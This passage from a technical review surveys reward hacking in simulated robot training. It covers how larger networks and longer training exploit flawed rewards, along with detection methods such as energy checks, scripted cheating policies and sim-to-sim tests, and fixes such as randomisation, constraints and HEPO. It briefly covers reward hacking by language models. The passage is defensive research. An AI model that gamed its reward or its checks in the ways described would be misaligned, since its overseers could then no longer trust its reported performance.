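*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is the standard reference on stronger optimisation and reward hacking, but it predates most of this work and does not study robots. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated problems: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones. They defined optimisation power as the range of policies that training can effectively search. They varied it mainly through the size of the neural network, and in some cases through longer training, finer control of actions or better observations.

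The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as the networks grew, and in four of them it fell suddenly. In one traffic problem, the aim was to shorten commutes, but the flawed reward measured average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the main road, which slowed the traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car before it could merge. This raised the average speed because the other cars no longer had to brake, but it made the stopped car's journey extremely long. The smaller networks' behavior would have given little warning of this.

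Pan and colleagues' finding about longer training is the most relevant to training thousands of robots at once. In Riverraid, the true and flawed rewards rose together at first, then the true reward fell while the flawed one kept rising. They didn't vary the number of parallel environments, so their results apply to massively parallel training only insofar as it lets people train for longer or use larger networks.

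However, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later found that larger models hacked less, although the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still did so 11.9 per cent of the time under the better reward. These models start with a lot of knowledge about the task, so a larger one may be more able to earn the reward by doing the task as intended. A walking policy that starts from random weights lacks this prior knowledge.

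*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studied language models trained on a learned reward. Performance grew roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward and K measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Once K exceeds log M, the formula gives no benefit from moving further, and performance can even fall. A handwritten robot reward has no equivalent of M, but it too is reliable only for the kinds of behaviour its designer had in mind.

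More training does harm only where the reward has a gap that the policy can exploit. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on two rewards, using the same task and optimiser. One reward was the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, and the other was a learned reward that judged the robot visually. Training on the learned reward increased failures in which the robot acted on the wrong object by 9.2 percentage points. Training on the simulator's record raised success at least as much and left such failures unchanged.

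### How often people can look and correct

Fast training makes it easier to catch mistakes. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* describes the usual routine as training, testing on the robot and correcting the setup, repeated until the policy is reliable. At 20 minutes each, a team can fit 24 training runs into an eight-hour day. Rudin and colleagues used their many short runs to tune the reward and remove unnecessary parts of the setup.

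However, each of those short runs contains about a month of experience that nobody watches, and someone who checks only the finished policy doesn't see how its behavior developed.

The risk also depends on how a team chooses among its runs. If a team makes 24 independent runs in a day, each with a 10 per cent chance of learning an exploit, the chance that at least one learns an exploit is 92 per cent. If the exploit produces a high reward and the team keeps the run with the highest reward, it may keep the exploit, because it is selecting by hand the way DexPBT selects automatically. Watching videos of the runs before choosing gives the team 24 chances to find the fault.

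Fixing one exploit doesn't guarantee that the next run will be free of them. In the hide-and-seek experiments, the hiders first learned to run away from the play area forever. Dharna and colleagues report that after the researchers fixed this, the agents discovered one fault after another in the physics engine. When the easiest way to earn reward is removed, the optimiser finds the next easiest, which may be the intended task or a less obvious exploit. Fast training shortens each round of fixing and retraining, but nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be.

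### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would plant two exploits in a walking task and vary the number of robots. One could be a rare physics glitch, such as a floor that pushes back too hard when a foot lands within a narrow range of speeds and angles. The researchers could adjust the range until an untrained policy triggers the glitch in about one episode in 100,000. The other could be a permanent flaw in the reward function, such as a small reward for dragging a knee. Because the researchers would know both exploits in advance, they could set the simulator to record every use.

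Changing the number of robots changes other things too, which makes its effect hard to isolate. *Position* (2026) reports that, in a simplified Atari game, switching from 128 parallel copies to one with the same number of updates made the policy worse. Restoring the original ratio of updates to data required collecting more steps from the single copy before each update. Three comparisons would separate these effects for 64 and 4,096 robots.

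| Held equal | 64 robots | 4,096 robots | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size and total experience | 1,536 steps each per update, 1,500 updates | 24 steps each per update, 1,500 updates | How varied each batch is |
| Steps per robot and total experience | 24 steps each per update, 96,000 updates | 24 steps each per update, 1,500 updates | How many samples each update averages |
| Steps per robot and number of updates | 2.3 million steps in total | 147 million steps in total | Batch size and the total amount of training |

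All the runs should use staggered starts and separate terrain to make the robots as independent as possible. Using minibatches of 1,536 samples in every run would also keep the number of network updates per sample the same.

In the second comparison, under the probability model, both groups should first encounter the rare glitch after about the same number of steps, as long as their policies are still similar. If the glitch then takes over more often with 64 robots, averaging offers some protection. If knee-dragging takes over more often with 4,096, the larger batches are making small gaps in the reward easier to exploit. A difference that appears only in the third comparison would suggest that the amount of training is responsible, although the batch size changes there too.

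The test should record when a robot first meets each exploit, how common the exploit becomes, and how much reward the finished policy loses when the researchers repair the fault. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an exploit can be present from the start, or can raise the reward without making task performance worse. Looking only for a rising reward alongside falling task performance would miss such exploits.

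Training varies so much between random seeds that a few runs with each group size wouldn't be enough. If an exploit took over in 20 per cent of runs with one group size and 50 per cent with the other, the researchers would need about 40 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Forty runs with 4,096 robots would take about 13 hours on one GPU. The 64-robot runs would take much longer to collect the same amount of experience, unless the researchers trained many separate groups on the GPU at once.

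## How do roboticists detect an exploit before it reaches a real robot?

Roboticists need several checks because each covers only part of what produces the score. It makes sense to start with the numbers that training already generates and to test on the physical robot last, because it can break.

### Numbers outside the reward

An exploit raises the total reward, so the total reward can't expose it. Roboticists therefore start by logging measures of the task that training doesn't maximise, such as the error in walking speed, the number of falls or the distance an object moved. One such measure is rarely enough. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), a study of simulated road traffic, describes a model that did well on a measure of speed control by making most of the road users stall. Two other measures revealed the fault, the share of road users that hardly moved and their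 average speed compared with recorded traffic.

Plotting each reward term separately shows which terms are raising the total. If the total rises because the robot is collecting more reward for time in the air while its speed tracking gets worse, the designer knows to inspect the air-time term. These plots can't reveal a fault that no term measures.

### A humanoid that never lifted its foot

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, documents how a designer's own numbers can mislead. Bora used PPO to train a simulated humanoid, 1.91 metres tall, in 2,048 Isaac Lab environments, adding skills over four stages. The study examined four layers of the setup that each stand in for something the designer wants, and found failures in all of them: the reward function, the curriculum (the rule that makes training harder as the policy improves), the evaluation statistics, and the reference motion that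 the robot should copy.

For rough terrain, Bora removed the reward penalty on turning the waist. The robot then walked with its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit at every step. It earned a reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 25.7 and 5.3 per cent for the corrected policy. Every logged statistic was better for the faulty policy, and only the constant waist angle showed the problem.

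The curriculum failed when the robot had to learn to lift one leg. It demanded a larger movement whenever the average error across ten joints was below 0.25 radians. The policy kept both feet on the floor, and the lifting hip missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), but the average error was only 0.06 to 0.07. If one joint in ten misses by e radians for 30 per cent of the motion, it adds just

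0.3 × e/10 = 0.03e

to the average. The hip would have to miss by 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, to reach the limit by itself. The timing was a clue. The curriculum advanced seven times, each time almost as soon as its rules allowed, and never held the policy back. Bora recommends counting such refusals, and checking the largest error and the force under the foot instead of the average.

The evaluation statistics were wrong in two ways. During training, measured foot height was 61 to 69 per cent of its target, but the policy didn't lift the foot at all once Bora switched off its random exploration. The random ankle movements had been tipping the foot onto its toe. In a separate balance test, 88 per cent of the robots fell after a sideways push of 0.5 metres per second, but only 50 per cent fell after a push of 2 metres per second from the same side. All the robots had started together,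 so every push came at the same point in the stride. Adding more robots would have made the result more precise without correcting this error. When Bora pushed each robot at a random moment, the share that fell while walking rose steadily with the strength of the push, from 3 to 47 per cent.

No robot could have copied the reference motion. With the leg raised, the robot's centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot, so it had to fall. Bora made seven changes to the reward, starting conditions and exploration before correcting the pose, and none produced a real lift. A simple balance calculation before training would have revealed the error.

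Bora used one training seed and no physical robot. The push test also isn't an example of reward hacking, because training never optimised its result. But a team that relies on a faulty test can still approve a bad policy.

### Too much video to watch

Bora's four stages took 14.2 hours and produced 660 million steps, which is 153 days of robot time at 50 steps per second. Someone who watched one robot at normal speed for the whole 14.2 hours would have seen about 0.4 per cent of those steps.

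Watching only the finished policy is more manageable, but a small sample can still miss a rare exploit. If 1 per cent of episodes contain one, the chance that 20 randomly chosen clips all miss it is

0.99²⁰ = 82 per cent.

If an exploit appears in 1 per cent of episodes, a reviewer must watch 299 randomly chosen clips to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At 20 seconds per clip, that takes about an hour and 40 minutes. Watching the clips with the highest rewards, forces or joint speeds is a better use of the time, provided the exploit affects one of those numbers.

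Video also misses some faults. At 30 frames per second, a contact error that lasts 3 milliseconds usually falls between two frames, and video doesn't show motor torque. Video is most useful for faults that nobody thought to measure, such as the unnatural gaits that human raters noticed in the BIRD study.

Automatic detectors can check more clips, but they make too many mistakes to find rare faults on their own. Song and colleagues cite FailBench, a test of how well vision-language models judge robot success, in which the best detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (guessing would give 0.5). Suppose a detector is right 77 per cent of the time on both good and bad clips. Among 10,000 clips with 100 exploits, it would flag 77 of the exploits and 2,277 of the good clips, so only about 3 per cent of the flagged clips would be exploits.

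### Checking the physics

A program can check every simulated robot for motion that would be impossible in reality. The most general test is conservation of energy. Friction and impacts remove energy, so the robot and the objects around it can't gain more than the motors supply:

ΔE ≤ Σ ∫ τ·q̇ dt,

where ΔE is the gain in energy, including energy stored by height and in springs, τ is a joint's torque and q̇ its speed. The invented robot dog that stamps on the floor and gets thrown forwards would fail this test.

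Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboARC*, built this check into a MuJoCo benchmark of 90 physical puzzles, such as separating two hooked pieces. During puzzle testing, their program reports a breakdown if the energy exceeds the robot's work by more than 0.1 joules, about enough to lift a 100-gram part by 10 cm. It also reports overlaps deeper than 10 mm. Much like Zhou and colleagues' SimuGuard, it reports sudden changes in speed without a cause. For most of the rigid puzzles, a solution doesn't count if a part overlaps something by more than 3 mm at any check, or by more than 2 mm for a quarter of a second.

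AI coding agents solved some puzzles in less than a tenth of the steps that the designers' solutions took. To check whether these short solutions were exploits, Wang and colleagues replayed 87 of them, along with 163 other successful runs, and measured every contact. The deepest overlap between parts in a typical short run was 0.12 mm. The deepest in any of the 250 runs was 2.13 mm, slightly less than the 2.18 mm in one of the designers' solutions. The short solutions therefore don't seem to depend on parts passing through each other.

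Some of the runs that passed would still be a concern on a real robot. On a bolt puzzle with a clearance of 0.075 mm, three solutions had overlaps of 0.33 to 0.44 mm, so a general limit of 3 mm is far too loose for tight assembly. In six runs, the robot pressed on a fixture with a force of 2.5 to 7.5 kilonewtons, which the rules permit. Of the 412 successful runs in which the agent had only sensor readings and a single attempt, 127 included an arm pressing at its torque limit. Limits on force and torque therefore have to account for what the real hardware can survive as well as the laws of physics.

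A robot that marches on the spot to collect reward breaks no physical law, so these checks can't detect it.

### Policies written to cheat

Designers can look for gaps in a reward by scripting policies that avoid the task and seeing how much they score. This requires no training, so a team can do it before the first long run. The simplest script has the robot do nothing, which is enough to show how much ANYmal's tracking terms reward standing still. Wang and colleagues require that an idle robot fail every puzzle.

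More elaborate scripts search for faults. Before releasing the puzzles, Wang and colleagues ran 46,662 episodes in which the robot pulled, rammed, threw and shook the parts, or carried out slightly altered versions of a correct solution. One strategy worked as an optimiser, keeping the command sequences that came closest to breaking the simulator and trying variations of them. The team also saved 50 sequences that had exposed earlier faults, and any corrected version must pass them. In the end, no sequence caused the simulator to record a false success.

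Language models can also write such scripts. In Song and colleagues' audit of success checks, a model proposed 568 situations that a check might misjudge. The check gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them, but a review of the images rejected about two-thirds of these. The cases left were mostly real faults, though different scripts had sometimes found the same one twice. Two people later looked at 50 of the rejected cases and found no real faults. The 61 remaining faults are therefore reliable, but nobody knows how many others the model did not propose.

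Passing these tests is limited evidence that a reward is safe. Wang and colleagues' 46,662 episodes are about a third of the number in the 20-minute ANYmal run, and PPO uses each batch to guide its search.

### Trying a second engine

An exploit that depends on one physics engine's errors should fail in an engine with different errors. *Humanoid-Gym* (2024) trains humanoids in Isaac Gym and tests them in MuJoCo before running them on two real robots. *RL from Physical Feedback* (2025) uses the same sequence, citing *Humanoid-Gym* for evidence that MuJoCo's physics is closer to reality than Isaac Gym's.

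The results of such sim-to-sim tests vary widely. In *PolySim* (2025), a humanoid policy trained only in Genesis succeeded in 12.1 per cent of trials in MuJoCo. *UniLab* (2026) moved policies in both directions between a MuJoCo-based engine and another called MotrixSim, running each for 100 episodes. Success stayed at 100 per cent for walking, a dance and a wall flip, and dropped noticeably only for a shuttle run.

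A policy can fail in the second engine because it is fragile or because its original result was luck, so the failure doesn't prove that it was exploiting the first. *PhySA* (2026) reports a method that reduced joint acceleration by 59.5 per cent in one MuJoCo training run but by an average of only 2.2 per cent in Isaac. Three further MuJoCo runs averaged a reduction of only 7.2 per cent, and neither average was statistically distinguishable from zero. Without those repeats, the difference between the engines could have been mistaken for an effect of the physics.

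#### When two engines make the same mistake

Passing a test in a second physics engine is weaker evidence if both engines use the same approximation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, groups Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART together because they simplify the limit on friction. Real friction has the same limit in every direction, so the permitted forces form a cone, which these engines replace with a pyramid. If an engine limits forward and sideways friction separately, each to μ times the load, the combined force along the diagonal can reach √2 times the real limit, or 41 per cent too much grip. A policy that learned to rely on this extra grip by pushing diagonally in one such engine could pass a test in another.

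MuJoCo and Drake, an engine often used in robotics research, keep the cone but relax a different rule, that bodies push on each other only when they touch. According to the survey, contact can then act across a gap of about

Δt · μ · v,

where Δt is the time step and v the sliding speed. A foot sliding at 1 metre per second with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a 2-millisecond step could ride 1.6 mm above the floor. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) also lists sliding contacts that lift off among the artefacts of such relaxations. The two engines aren't identical. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) finds no physical justification for how MuJoCo sets the softness of contacts and considers Drake's method more physical. Versions matter too, since *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) describes Drake using a spring-and-damper model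 instead.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its policy relies on an exploit, and an honest policy passes the second engine 90 per cent of the time. If the engines' errors are unrelated, an exploit might pass 10 per cent of the time, and a pass lowers the team's estimate to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 4.5 per cent.

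If the engines share the error and the exploit passes 80 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to 28 per cent.

The shared assumption may also be in the robot model. In *∇Mimic* (2026), fully trained policies transferred between two engines with no measurable loss when both used the same robot model. But turning on collisions between the robot's limbs cut the score of a policy from another training system from 0.87 to 0.75. Testing in two engines that both let the limbs pass through each other would not have revealed this problem.

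*ComplexMimic* (2026) tests its Isaac Gym policies in Isaac Lab, but both simulators normally use PhysX. *GBC* (2025) trained its policy in Isaac Sim and treats a successful run in MuJoCo as confirmation that the policy isn't overfitted to Isaac Sim. That run is reasonable evidence that the policy doesn't rely on errors particular to PhysX, but it can't rule out errors in the robot model or gaps in the reward. A stricter success check helps detect gaps in the reward. When *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a mug-grasping policy from PhysX to Newton, it counted a grasp only if both sides of the gripper were touching the handle.

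### Simulators that are themselves learned

Some policies train inside a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and commands. The network uses each prediction to make the next one, so small errors can accumulate, and a policy can exploit them as it would a fault in a physics engine.

The obvious check on a learned simulator is to compare its predictions with recorded motion. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) tested whether this check identifies simulators that produce walking policies. Singh trained policies inside different versions of the Robotic World Model, a published network that simulates the ANYmal D robot, and ran them in a hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot. In the MuJoCo model, the original researchers' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

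Singh made 18 copies of the published network and trained them a little further on motion from the MuJoCo model. All 18 predicted that motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Twenty training updates at the original learning rate were enough to cause such a failure.

Singh also trained networks from scratch on 6 million steps of MuJoCo data. The table compares the most accurate one with the published network. The errors are fractions of each quantity's normal variation, and the last row shows the result of running the original researchers' policy inside each network.

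| | Published network | Network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Error after 1 step | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| Error after 8 steps | 0.149 | 0.124 |
| Error after 100 steps (2 seconds) | 0.354 | 0.280 |
| Error after 368 steps (7.4 seconds) | 0.718 | 1.616 |
| Simulated episodes in which a good policy fell | 0% | 39% |

Recorded motion covers only what the robot did, but a policy in training tries many other movements. Singh had earlier rebuilt versions of the network from 200 seconds of recorded walking that contained no falls. Policies trained in these versions strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the original policy did. They fell in every MuJoCo episode, but the networks predicted a fall in at most 0.2 per cent of the episodes they simulated. Singh describes this as the policy finding simulator errors that work in its favour.

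Running a trusted policy inside the network was a better check. Across the published network and its 18 copies, the policy's tracking reward had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked. The error eight steps ahead ranked the networks partly in reverse. But all 19 networks share an origin, so the check may only measure how much each differs from the published one. The check also requires a policy that already walks. Singh's main planned comparisons between checks were inconclusive, and the audit involved no physical robot.

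Singh's first measure of success ranked two badly damaged networks third and fourth out of nine because their policies never fell, even though they only stood still. Under a later measure, standing still scored 0.069, compared with 0.942 for the original policy.

Learned simulators that generate video have no contact forces to log. *RoboProbe* (2026) instead checks the video for objects that move before the robot touches them, bodies that pass through each other and robot parts that bend. A program first selects suspicious frames, and a vision-language model then examines them.

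Handwritten simulators are also reliable only within limits. Maloney and colleagues suggest that their fish simulator is valid only for moderate strokes like those they used to calibrate it. Roboticists can therefore log how far a policy strays from those strokes to spot a possible exploit before any test in water.

### Trials on the robot

Physical trials are the only check free of simulation errors, but they are slow and can damage the robot, so teams work up to them in stages. *Booster Lab* runs each policy in two simulators, first MuJoCo and then Webots, with the Webots test using the same robot model and software interface as the real machine. A failure at any stage, including on the robot, can lead to changes in the training setup. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) trains in Isaac Lab but validates in a MuJoCo model fitted to measurements of the hardware. This provides stronger evidence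 than testing in a second engine with the same unmeasured assumptions. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) uses the same observation and control code in its sim-to-sim test and on the robot, so the test can also expose bugs in that code.

Policies often do worse on a real robot than in simulation. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy's success rate was higher in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Among paired attempts with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. The researchers attribute much of the trouble with bins to the real bin being far lighter and easier to knock away than the simulated one. That is an error in the simulation, but it isn't evidence that the policies had learned to exploit the error.

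Similar average success rates in simulation and on a real robot can also hide larger differences on particular tasks. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) reports an average of 91 per cent on single tasks both in simulation and on a real humanoid. For sequences of tasks, the averages were 69 per cent in simulation and 70 per cent on the robot. However, success at crouching and then sitting fell from 73 per cent in simulation to 60 per cent on the robot, while success at going through a door and walking on rose from 71 to 100 per cent.

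A team can tell an exploit from an ordinary mismatch between simulation and reality only by examining how the robot fails. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026), a policy that turned and pushed a cube succeeded in 99.2 per cent of simulated episodes but only 19 of 25 real ones. For sharp turns, it pivoted the cube on one corner, often using the edge of the robot's wrist. Small errors in the shape of the contact made pivoting unreliable, and the real polystyrene corners became rounder with use. Pivoting is a legitimate way to turn a cube, so the policy's behaviour looks more like a fragile strategy than an exploit.

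A short series of successful trials can't rule out a rare fault either. Even after 25 successes in a row, a failure rate of 11 per cent is still within the usual 95 per cent confidence limit.

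## Which fixes work, and what do they cost?

The surest way to remove an exploit is to correct its cause. Zhou and colleagues did this by changing one constant in PhysX, and Tang and colleagues by discounting episodes in which the peg cut into the socket. Better motor models similarly prevent policies from exploiting impossible torques. But a team has to find the cause first, and an incomplete reward function may have no single line to repair, so roboticists also use general fixes that don't require a diagnosis. Few of the robot studies count exploits. Most measure reward, tracking error or success on a real robot, so their evidence about reward hacking is indirect.

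### Varying the physics

Because domain randomisation varies properties such as friction, mass and delay across environments, an exploit that needs one exact value stops paying. Suppose a stamping gait throws the robot forwards only when the friction coefficient is between 0.70 and 0.72. It earns 10 extra points when it works and loses 1 when it doesn't. With friction fixed at 0.71, it always works. If friction varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.0, the gait works in one environment in 30, and the average gain is

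(1/30) × 10 − (29/30) × 1 = −0.63 points.

PPO now makes the gait less likely, but it would still favor a gait that earned more than 29 points when it worked. The protection also weakens if the policy can work out the friction. Ha and colleagues describe policies that use a history of observations to infer properties they can't measure. Such a policy could learn to stamp only on the floors where stamping works.

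Randomisation does not remove an error that every environment shares. PhysX's faulty triangle test gives the same wrong result at any friction setting, and a reward function that doesn't penalise dragging a leg has the same gap for heavy and light robots.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, express this limit mathematically. They rearrange the equations of motion so that all the randomised effects appear as one extra torque on the joints:

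total torque = τ + τ_DR(s; p),

where τ is the torque the policy requests, s is the robot's state and p is the set of randomised parameters. The simulator's formulas fix the form of τ_DR, so changing p can only produce errors that those formulas can express. If the simulator has no formula for springy joints, no combination of friction and mass will imitate them.

Cha and colleagues replaced τ_DR with the output of a small neural network. The program gives this network new random weights at the start of each episode, and the network turns the robot's state into disturbances of up to 50 newton-metres (Nm) at the joints and 80 newtons on the body. Nobody trains the network, because it only has to make the physics wrong in a different way each episode. Half of the 4,096 environments stay undisturbed because the robot needs them to learn a proper gait.

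The team compared this method with ordinary domain randomisation and with random forces that don't depend on the robot's state. All the policies controlled TOCABI, a humanoid that is 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms.

| Test | Domain randomisation | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated speed with springs added to the joints (target 0.8 m/s) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
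| Policies still walking after 60 seconds on soft, rough simulated ground | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Simulated success with parameters outside the randomised ranges | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
| Real robot on a soft gym mat | All policies fell | Some fell or veered badly | All stayed upright |

The three methods performed about equally well on the laboratory floor. The first row also slightly overstates the new method's advantage, because the domain-randomised policies were already slower before the springs were added, reaching only 0.42 metres per second compared with 0.83 for the random networks. The results show robustness to unfamiliar physics, but Cha and colleagues didn't look for exploits. Random torques should disrupt an exploit that depends on exact timing, but they won't stop a robot from scraping its knee to get a better speed score.

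#### When variation makes a policy timid

Too much variation makes a policy cautious, because it has to survive the worst case without being able to detect it. A robot turning in a circle of radius r slips if its speed exceeds √(μgr), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. With a radius of 1 metre, the limit is 2.8 metres per second when μ is 0.8 and 1.4 when μ is 0.2. If the policy can't sense the friction and falls are heavily penalized, it has to take every such turn at the lower speed.

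Randomisation can make policies so cautious that humanoids fail to learn agile movements, according to *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). Badly chosen randomisation ranges can do worse, and in the DrEureka trials they left the real robot dog barely moving.

Randomisation isn't always necessary either. Ha and colleagues list policies for Cassie and the four-legged A1 that transferred without randomised physics. Soft joint control and an estimate of the body's speed were among the main reasons transfer worked for Laikago, another four-legged robot.

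### Limits that a policy can't buy off

A penalty won't stop a behaviour that adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. Suppose a robot gets 1 point per step when it walks within its torque limit and 1.1 when it exceeds the limit. With a penalty of 0.05, exceeding the limit still gives 1.05, so the policy exceeds it at every step. The designer can raise the penalty to 0.2, but may have to raise it again after changing any other reward term that makes extra torque useful.

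*CaT* ("constraints as terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) replaces penalties with scaled-down rewards. When a robot breaks a limit, the algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ, where δ is between 0 and 1. On average, this is equivalent to ending the episode with probability δ. The simulated robot keeps moving, though, so the policy can still learn to return within the limit.

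With a discount factor of 0.99, walking within the limit for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. If δ is 0.25, one violation reduces this to

0.75 × (1.1 + 0.99 × 100) = 75 points.

The policy loses 25 points to gain 0.1. If it breaks the limit at every step, the total is only 0.75 × 1.1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.75) = 3.2 points. Doubling every reward doubles both the loss and the gain, so the violation still lowers the total. A big enough one-off reward could outweigh a δ of 0.25, but no reward can outweigh a δ of 1, which removes all reward from the moment of the violation onwards.

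The size of δ depends on how badly the robot breaks the limit:

δ = p × (violation / largest recent violation),

with the fraction capped at 1. If several limits are broken, the largest δ applies. For hard limits, such as those on knee collisions and foot impacts, p is 1. For soft limits, such as torque, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. As the policy improves, the largest recent violation shrinks, so small violations become more costly. The method needs positive rewards, because a policy that expected to lose points could break a limit on purpose to stop the losses, just as a robot can by falling over.

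Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a small robot dog, Solo-12, in Isaac Gym with 4,096 environments and more than 60 limits. On flat simulated ground, their policies exceeded the 3 Nm torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for N-P3O, a more complicated constrained-learning method. They also earned more reward. When every limit was hard, the policy learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit.

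The team then tested three versions on a real obstacle course, with four training runs each and ten attempts per obstacle.

| Version | Success on all obstacles | Success on stairs climbed sideways | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed as a reward | 79.4% | 42.5% | 0.5% |
| Commanded speed as a limit | 90.6% | 85.0% | 1.7% |
| Style limits on all terrain | 34.4% | 40.0% | 3.7% |

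The first version often did not attempt to climb the stairs sideways. Treating speed as a limit also penalized not climbing, and the robot climbed more often but strained its motors more. The style limits, such as keeping the torso level, suit flat ground but conflict with climbing, so the first two versions switched them off on rough terrain.

Gao and colleagues also found that a strict rule for ending episodes works better if it starts out loose. Their humanoid had to copy recorded jumps, but it learned to stay on the ground to avoid penalties for landing badly. They first ended an episode only when the robot strayed 1.5 metres from the recording, then gradually reduced the limit to 0.3 metres.

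A limit works only against faults that someone has thought to list. *Correlated Proxies* makes this objection to constrained learning in general, arguing that the approach moves the difficulty from writing a reward to choosing the constraints.

### Learning a style from recordings

A dragging leg is easy to recognise but hard to describe in code. Adversarial motion priors, which Peng and colleagues introduced for computer animation in 2021, replace the description with recordings of good movement. A second network, the discriminator, looks at short transitions from one pose to the next. It learns to give a score of 1 to transitions from the recordings and −1 to those from the policy. If D is the discriminator's score, the policy earns a style reward of

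max(0, 1 − (D − 1)²/4).

The discriminator gives a reward of 1 to a transition that looks like recorded motion, 0.75 to a doubtful one with D = 0, and 0 to an obvious fake. The designer adds this reward to the task reward. The discriminator trains alongside the policy, so if the policy finds an odd movement that scores well, that movement becomes a new example for the discriminator to learn to reject. A fixed reward function or a fixed video judge does not get updated in this way.

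In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) used the method on a real four-legged robot. A few seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd were enough to produce an energy-efficient gait with natural transitions, without a complex handwritten reward.

A motion prior discourages faults that show up in the robot's pose and are absent from the recordings, such as vibrating joints or a leg that never lifts. It can't detect excessive motor torque or a false contact force if the resulting movement looks normal. It also discourages useful movements that the recordings lack. Cha and colleagues chose another method for TOCABI because motion priors trained on limited recordings often fail on rough ground or when stepping sideways. They add that training can be unstable and the policy may copy only a few of the recorded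 movements.

### Requiring progress on the task

Some fixes leave the reward terms alone and change how the algorithm uses them. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, separate the task reward, such as whether a cabinet is open, from the heuristic reward, which contains all the terms meant to help the robot learn. Their method, HEPO, trains two policies together. One maximises only the heuristic reward. The other maximises both rewards, but must do at least as well on the task as the first:

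maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H).

J is the total task reward, H is the total heuristic reward, and π_H is the policy trained only on the heuristic. HEPO enforces the condition by multiplying the task reward by 1 + α, where α rises when the main policy does worse than π_H on the task and falls when it does better. Each policy collects half of the rollouts and both learn from all of them, so HEPO needs no more simulation than PPO.

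Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on nine Isaac Gym tasks and 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, with five training runs per method. HEPO had a 62 per cent chance of doing better on the task than PPO trained on the benchmarks' carefully designed heuristic rewards. Adding the task reward to the heuristic one did slightly worse than using the heuristic alone. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone, because it preserves the best policy but doesn't ensure that PPO finds it.

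HEPO helped more when the rewards were poor. Twelve graduate students wrote heuristic rewards for an arm that had to open a cabinet. On a scale where the benchmark's own reward gives 1, policies trained on the students' rewards averaged 0.44 with PPO and 0.94 with HEPO. Both averages leave out the top and bottom quarters of runs. Two of the students had used the wrong sign for distance, so the robot got more reward for moving away from the cabinet.

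HEPO needs a task reward that is correct and that the simulator can measure. If the task reward is distance travelled, HEPO does nothing to stop a humanoid from sliding along on its hips. A very bad heuristic also sets a low standard, since almost any policy can match one that never opens the cabinet. Training two policies takes more memory, and HEPO is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

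*Correlated Proxies* uses a reference policy to prevent reward hacking as well as to define it. The method penalises a policy for visiting situations that the reference rarely visits, where the proxy is least likely to be reliable. If the new policy spends a share m of its time in a situation where the reference spends a share b, that situation adds

m(m/b − 1)

to a measure called the χ² divergence. Suppose human drivers spend 0.1 per cent of their time stopped on a slip road, and a trained policy spends 10 per cent. This adds 9.9. The KL divergence, the measure commonly used in training language models, would grow by only about 0.46, so it reacts much less strongly to rare behaviour that has become common.

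The paper proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and both gains are in standard deviations of reward. If r is 0.8 and the divergence is 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With the same r and a divergence of 9.9, the proxy gain has to exceed about 1.9 before the bound guarantees any true gain.

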